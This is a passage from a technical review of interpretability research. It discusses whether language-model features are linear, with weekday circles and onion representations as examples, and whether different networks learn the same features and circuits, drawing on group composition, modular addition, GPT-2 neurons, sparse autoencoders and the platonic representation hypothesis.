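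In the main experiment, they changed a model's activations at the word "Monday". They replaced the component in the plane of the circle with the point for another day, say Friday, and everything else with the average over all the prompts, which removed any other trace of Monday. If later layers use the circle to determine the day, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should move from Wednesday towards Sunday. This worked almost as well in early layers of Mistral and Llama as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a Friday prompt. They also tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

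### Two senses of "linear"

Bereska and Gavves call the circles "multi-dimensional, non-linear representations". In a later version of their paper, Engels and colleagues explain that this depends on the sense of "linear". A circle lies in a plane, so a model can write each day as

$$h = \cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions and $\theta$ is the day's angle. This is a sum of directions, and a linear probe can read both coordinates. It can even pick out single days. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the component along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. What the circle lacks is a single direction along which the day increases from Monday to Sunday.

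The circles are therefore evidence that some features have more than one dimension, but these features could still occupy linear subspaces. A small change to Hypothesis 2, from "directions" to "directions or small sets of directions", would make it consistent with the circles.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that this change does not cover. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a running state, so the final state has to hold every token and its position. The smallest networks used the same directions for all positions and distinguished the positions by scale.

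A decimal number works in a similar way. The number 3.5 can store a 3 followed by a 5 in a single quantity. Multiplying it by a constant will never isolate the 5, so one has to identify the 3 and subtract it first. Csordás and colleagues call representations with this structure onion representations, because reading them means peeling off one layer after another.

To test this, they edited tokens in the stored state and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. One method assumed that each position had its own linear subspace, and another assumed that each pair of neighbouring tokens did. The onion method subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled by a factor for that position.

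| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

This result refutes the claim that networks only use linear encodings. But it comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, and the larger networks did have linear subspaces. It seems compatible with the weaker claim that networks "frequently" use linear encodings, at least for networks with spare capacity.

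### Later tests of the circles

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously. When they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its point moved towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this and found that the days behave more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

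They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. The hour shifted a day's angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. They then steered the model halfway from one day to the next and had it predict an hour, with prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

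The gaps between days do not seem to represent uncertainty either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre instead of around the ring. In web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

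They also measured how strongly small changes to an early layer affected a late one. The effect was weakest near the seven days and stronger between them, as expected if the days are separate states. This evidence is less conclusive because the model's tendency to output the names of the days explains part of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete to begin with, so a ring for something continuous, such as colour, might behave differently.

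Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, question whether models calculate with the circle at all. They found that to find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around a circle of twelve months.

Their best evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. They took the part of the activations that held the answer to a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then output the sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve. In the other direction, inserting the result of "6+8=" into a month question tended to produce "February".

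The model does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a calendar circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed an earlier one, but that would still leave the separate results for 9 and 21 unexplained.

They instead found another set of circles at layer 18. The model represents a sum $n$ partly through the pairs $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$, with periods $T$ such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main block, accounts for most of that block's contribution to these sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

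Several of Engels and colleagues' claims are still supported. Both later papers found the calendar circles again, and neither contradicts the experiment in which replacing Monday's point with another day's changed the answer. That experiment altered the input to the calculation, so it shows that later layers take the day from the circle, but not how they add to it. The claim that models do the addition on the calendar circle now looks wrong for Llama 3.1 8B but remains open for Mistral, which Feucht and colleagues did not test. Little evidence still supports the claim about continuous time. The general claim that some features need more than one dimension has gained support, because the number circles also have two dimensions and steering with them changed the model's answers.

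Bereska and Gavves wrote that experiments had confirmed the calendar circles as "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", but the experiments showed only that the circles were an input to the computation.

### The arrangement of directions

Bereska and Gavves also cite a 2024 study by Park and others as evidence that feature directions are arranged meaningfully. In that study, categories such as "mammal" and "bird" form the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The vector from a broad concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad concept, so "mammal" minus "animal" is at right angles to "animal".

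In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and that random choices can produce similar ones. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form the corners of a tetrahedron, whatever they represent. Random directions in such spaces are also almost always close to perpendicular, as in the earlier coin-flip proof.

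Lee and colleagues explain why comparing the result with a random vector does not help. Suppose a random vector $r$ takes the place of "animal", and $a$ is the vector for "mammal". Then

$$(a-r)\cdot r = a\cdot r - \|r\|^2 \approx -\|r\|^2,$$

because $a$ and $r$ are nearly perpendicular. If they have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71. The random case is therefore far from perpendicular just because $r$ has a length, and the contrast with "animal" reveals little about hierarchy. Park and others' theory also covers only the final layer. Language models may still arrange concepts by meaning, but these tests are poor evidence for it.

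### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues ask whether the linear representation hypothesis is a hypothesis at all. They use a distinction from Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) between a strong version, which holds that all features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, which holds that some are. The onion representations refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that they only claimed some features are linear. Confirming it for one feature also reveals little about other features or other models.

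They propose to replace "some features" with one named feature, and to fix the model, the place in the model and the dataset as well. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at that place for an input $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct value of the feature. The model has formed a linear representation if there are weights $W$ and $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell\left(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

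Here $D$ is the dataset, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researcher will accept. To show that the model also uses the representation, the researcher must change it and observe the expected change in the output.

In Othello, with a tolerance of 5% of squares, the test for "mine" and "yours" fails at the first two of the eight places that Nanda and colleagues measured and succeeds at the other six. The test for "black" and "white" fails at all eight. The steering experiment supports the separate claim about use. Specifying the place removes an apparent conflict about the calendar circles. Engels and colleagues changed activations at the name of the day, while Feucht and colleagues located the addition at the end of the prompt.

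The proposal leaves open what counts as linear. Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong version, yet it can pass their test. A linear probe on the circle can recover $y(x)$ if it is a pair of coordinates on the circle, but no linear probe can recover it accurately if it is a number from 1 to 7. The activations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how the researcher writes down the feature.

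Under this proposal, Hypothesis 2 is a template that becomes testable once someone fills in the blanks, and the review's evidence is a list of cases where the filled-in version held. Such a list can't show that features are "frequently" linear. To show that, someone would have to draw a fair sample of a network's features and count how many are linear, but nobody has a complete set to sample from. Researchers mostly test features they already had a name for, often with methods that can only find linear structure. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, and many of those they classified assumed the hypothesis to justify such methods.

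## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

Features are the units of a network's representations. Bereska and Gavves describe the network's computations in terms of circuits, which they define as sub-graphs of the network made of features and the weights connecting them. In a vision model, for example, weights might combine several edge features into a feature for a curve.

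A motif is a feature or circuit that recurs across different models and tasks. Examples include curve detectors in vision models and the induction circuit, which helps language models continue text that repeats. If "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a document and the text later reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit copies what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction.

### Weak and strong universality

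Motifs raise the question of how much else recurs. Bereska and Gavves give two hypotheses:

- Weak universality (their Hypothesis 3) holds that common principles govern how networks learn to solve certain tasks, and that models generally converge on analogous solutions. The particular features and circuits can vary with the architecture, the training settings and the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights.
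- Strong universality (Hypothesis 4) holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques.

The word "core" makes the strong version somewhat harder to refute, because if two networks share only a few features, a defender could reply that those are the core ones.

Bereska and Gavves give two possible causes of convergence. One is inductive bias: the way networks are built and trained favours some solutions over others. The other is natural abstractions, an idea they take from a 2023 paper by Chan and others. Concepts such as "tree" or "velocity" summarise the world well while leaving out most of the detail, so any system that learns about the world might arrive at them. Inductive biases could make only similar networks converge, whereas natural abstractions should also produce convergence between very different systems,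 including brains.

Universality would greatly reduce the work needed to interpret models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope of a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult automatically when interpreting a new model. If low-level circuits are completely different in every model, putting a lot of manual work into one model makes less sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that, if only the weak form of universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

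### Networks that learn group composition

Bereska and Gavves conclude that the evidence supports the weak form but not the strong one. They cite *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. Examples include adding hours on a 12-hour clock and the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and has to output their combination $ab$.

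Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks do this in three steps:

1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score every possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The score is highest when $c = ab$.

On the clock, $\rho(a)$ could be a rotation by $30a$ degrees. The score is then $2\cos(30^\circ(a+b-c))$. For 8 + 6, the correct answer, 2, has a score of 2, while 1 and 3 each have a score of 1.73. Rotations by $150a$ degrees would also work, since they give each hour a different angle. Every group has a fixed collection of such basic sets of matrices, and a network can use any sufficient selection from it.

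They trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. In the network they studied most closely, which learned the shuffles of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and removing the remaining variation did not make the network worse.

Across 50 more seeds on the same shuffles, however, the networks did not all use the same sets of matrices. Most used two sets, but some used more. The data and architecture were identical, so only the starting weights could have caused these differences. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simpler matrices, but the networks only tended to do so. They took the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the varying matrices as evidence against the strong form.

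Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) dispute this algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and found that the networks instead break the problem down using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. If Stander and colleagues are right, Chughtai and colleagues misidentified the common solution. This weakens the review's main evidence but doesn't refute weak universality, because Stander and colleagues also found a common kind of solution.

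### One algorithm or several for modular addition

Modular addition, or addition on a clock, seemed a clearer case against universality. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for it, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, while the "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

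Averaging works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to determine which line it is. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Some networks contain both algorithms.

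McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that are close together on a rescaled circle. Neurons with different frequencies use different rescalings, and only the correct answer fits all of them well.

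They tested this on networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza architectures. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and their measurements matched this. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception and use every available frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that universality is "likely to hold in modular addition", though it analyzes only that task.

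This is good evidence for weak universality, but not for the strong form, because each network can implement the abstract algorithm with different, random frequencies. It also shows how much the answer depends on the level of description, since clock and pizza are different algorithms at one level and the same algorithm at a higher one. Someone could defend weak universality against almost any counterexample by moving to a more abstract description, much as a researcher can respond to a failed linear probe by proposing a different feature. McCracken and colleagues' version is more convincing than such a defense because they made a numerical prediction that could have failed.

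Even a solution that all small networks share may not appear in a language model. Adding months is modular addition with 12 numbers, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B first calculates the ordinary sum and then converts it to a month. This limits what researchers can infer from small networks, but it doesn't contradict either hypothesis, since the model was trained on far more than modular addition.

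### Neurons shared across GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for universality in language models under conditions that should have made it easy to find. They used five GPT-2 Medium models trained on the same data but with different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most.

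With so many candidates, the best match will correlate somewhat by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer's activations and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar for Pythia-160M and about 4.2% for GPT-2 Small.

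The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, some to medical text, and one to any token that followed a comma. A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one stage of training to the next, and that switching them off made predictions significantly worse.

The five copies were also organised similarly. In all of them, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens became common after about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower it outnumbered them near the end. The copies were therefore much more alike in the kinds of neurons they had, and where, than in the individual neurons, which fits the weak form well.

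The low percentage is strong evidence against universal neurons but weaker evidence against universal features. If networks store features in superposition, two networks could have the same features but spread them over neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggested repeating the comparison with the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

Researchers often haven't checked whether different networks learn the same circuits. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a model trained with a different seed. This matters if they want to use a model to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, and warns against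 treating its circuits as an account of the disease without checking that they recur in retrained models.

### Autoencoders that disagree about the same network

Comparing autoencoder entries is also difficult because two autoencoders can learn different features from the same network and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 entries and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights, and if both sets of weights gave the same pairing.

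Only 42% of the entries were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each one's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched entries were still easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses some meaningful patterns.

The autoencoders were all describing the same network, so differences between networks can't explain this disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of entries active, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders trained with such a penalty found over 90% agreement. Longer lists reduced agreement, and longer training increased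 it.

A comparison of two networks needs to account for how much autoencoders trained on the same network differ. If autoencoders trained on two different networks shared 40% of their entries, they would agree about as much as those Paulo and Belrose trained on a single network, so the low overlap would not by itself show that the networks differ.

Some of the disagreement may also be superficial. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Gerasimov and others found that the entries that rarely match lie mostly in subspaces that do recur from run to run. Suppose, for example, that two autoencoders each describe a circular feature with three evenly spaced entries, but one set is rotated 60 degrees relative to the other. The closest entries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both autoencoders found the same plane.

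Comparing feature directions directly may be the wrong way to tell whether two networks have learned the same features, because in layers without a privileged basis, training does not favor one orientation of the features over another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two networks have the same features if some rotation makes their directions match, and reports data consistent with this from a small transformer and Pythia-70M.

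Alternatively, the tool may work well enough and there may be no unique set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view, and regard the entries as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. Their experiment can't settle this, since poor optimisation could produce the same disagreement even if a unique set existed.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

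Researchers can also compare networks by which inputs they treat as similar, without matching individual features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as different shadows of the same world. They suggest that networks converge because learning more tasks leaves fewer workable solutions, larger models are more likely to find the same one, and networks favour simple solutions.

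Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten pairs whose images the vision model placed nearest and the ten whose captions the language model placed nearest, then measured the overlap between the two sets. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or poor alignment.

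Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate such scores. Wider layers can look similar by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled which image went with which caption and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. After the correction, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

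*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison varied two things at once, because the local measure ignored exact distances and the global ones did not. The paper added a global measure that also ignores exact distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Networks converged by this measure too. When the distances also had to agree, the trend weakened at both scales. Networks therefore seem to converge more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

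The agreement between vision and language models also remains limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it is mostly coarse and is weaker for the ordering of items within a class. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

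Text models can be similar enough that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do this without seeing the same text embedded by both models. They tested 14 pairings in which the untranslated vectors were useless for finding the right match. After translation, the closest of about 8,000 candidates was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases. On medical records, which were unlike the training data, accuracy fell to 1% for one pairing. Training was also unstable, so they had to train several times and keep the best result.

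These results support the idea that networks learn similar relationships between inputs, and the link between vision and language is some evidence for natural abstractions. But the networks could still have different features. Two vision models could place the same dog photos close together, one because of the animals' ears and snouts and the other because of the grass behind them. Even if the geometry matched exactly, later layers could use it differently, so that one network might read "blue" and "square" separately while another reads only "blue square". Distances between activations also contain no information about the weights, so they can't show whether two networks have the same circuits.

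A low similarity score also does not prove that two networks have learned different features. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that two networks that store the same sparse features in superposition can score low on a standard similarity measure, even when those features can be recovered from both.
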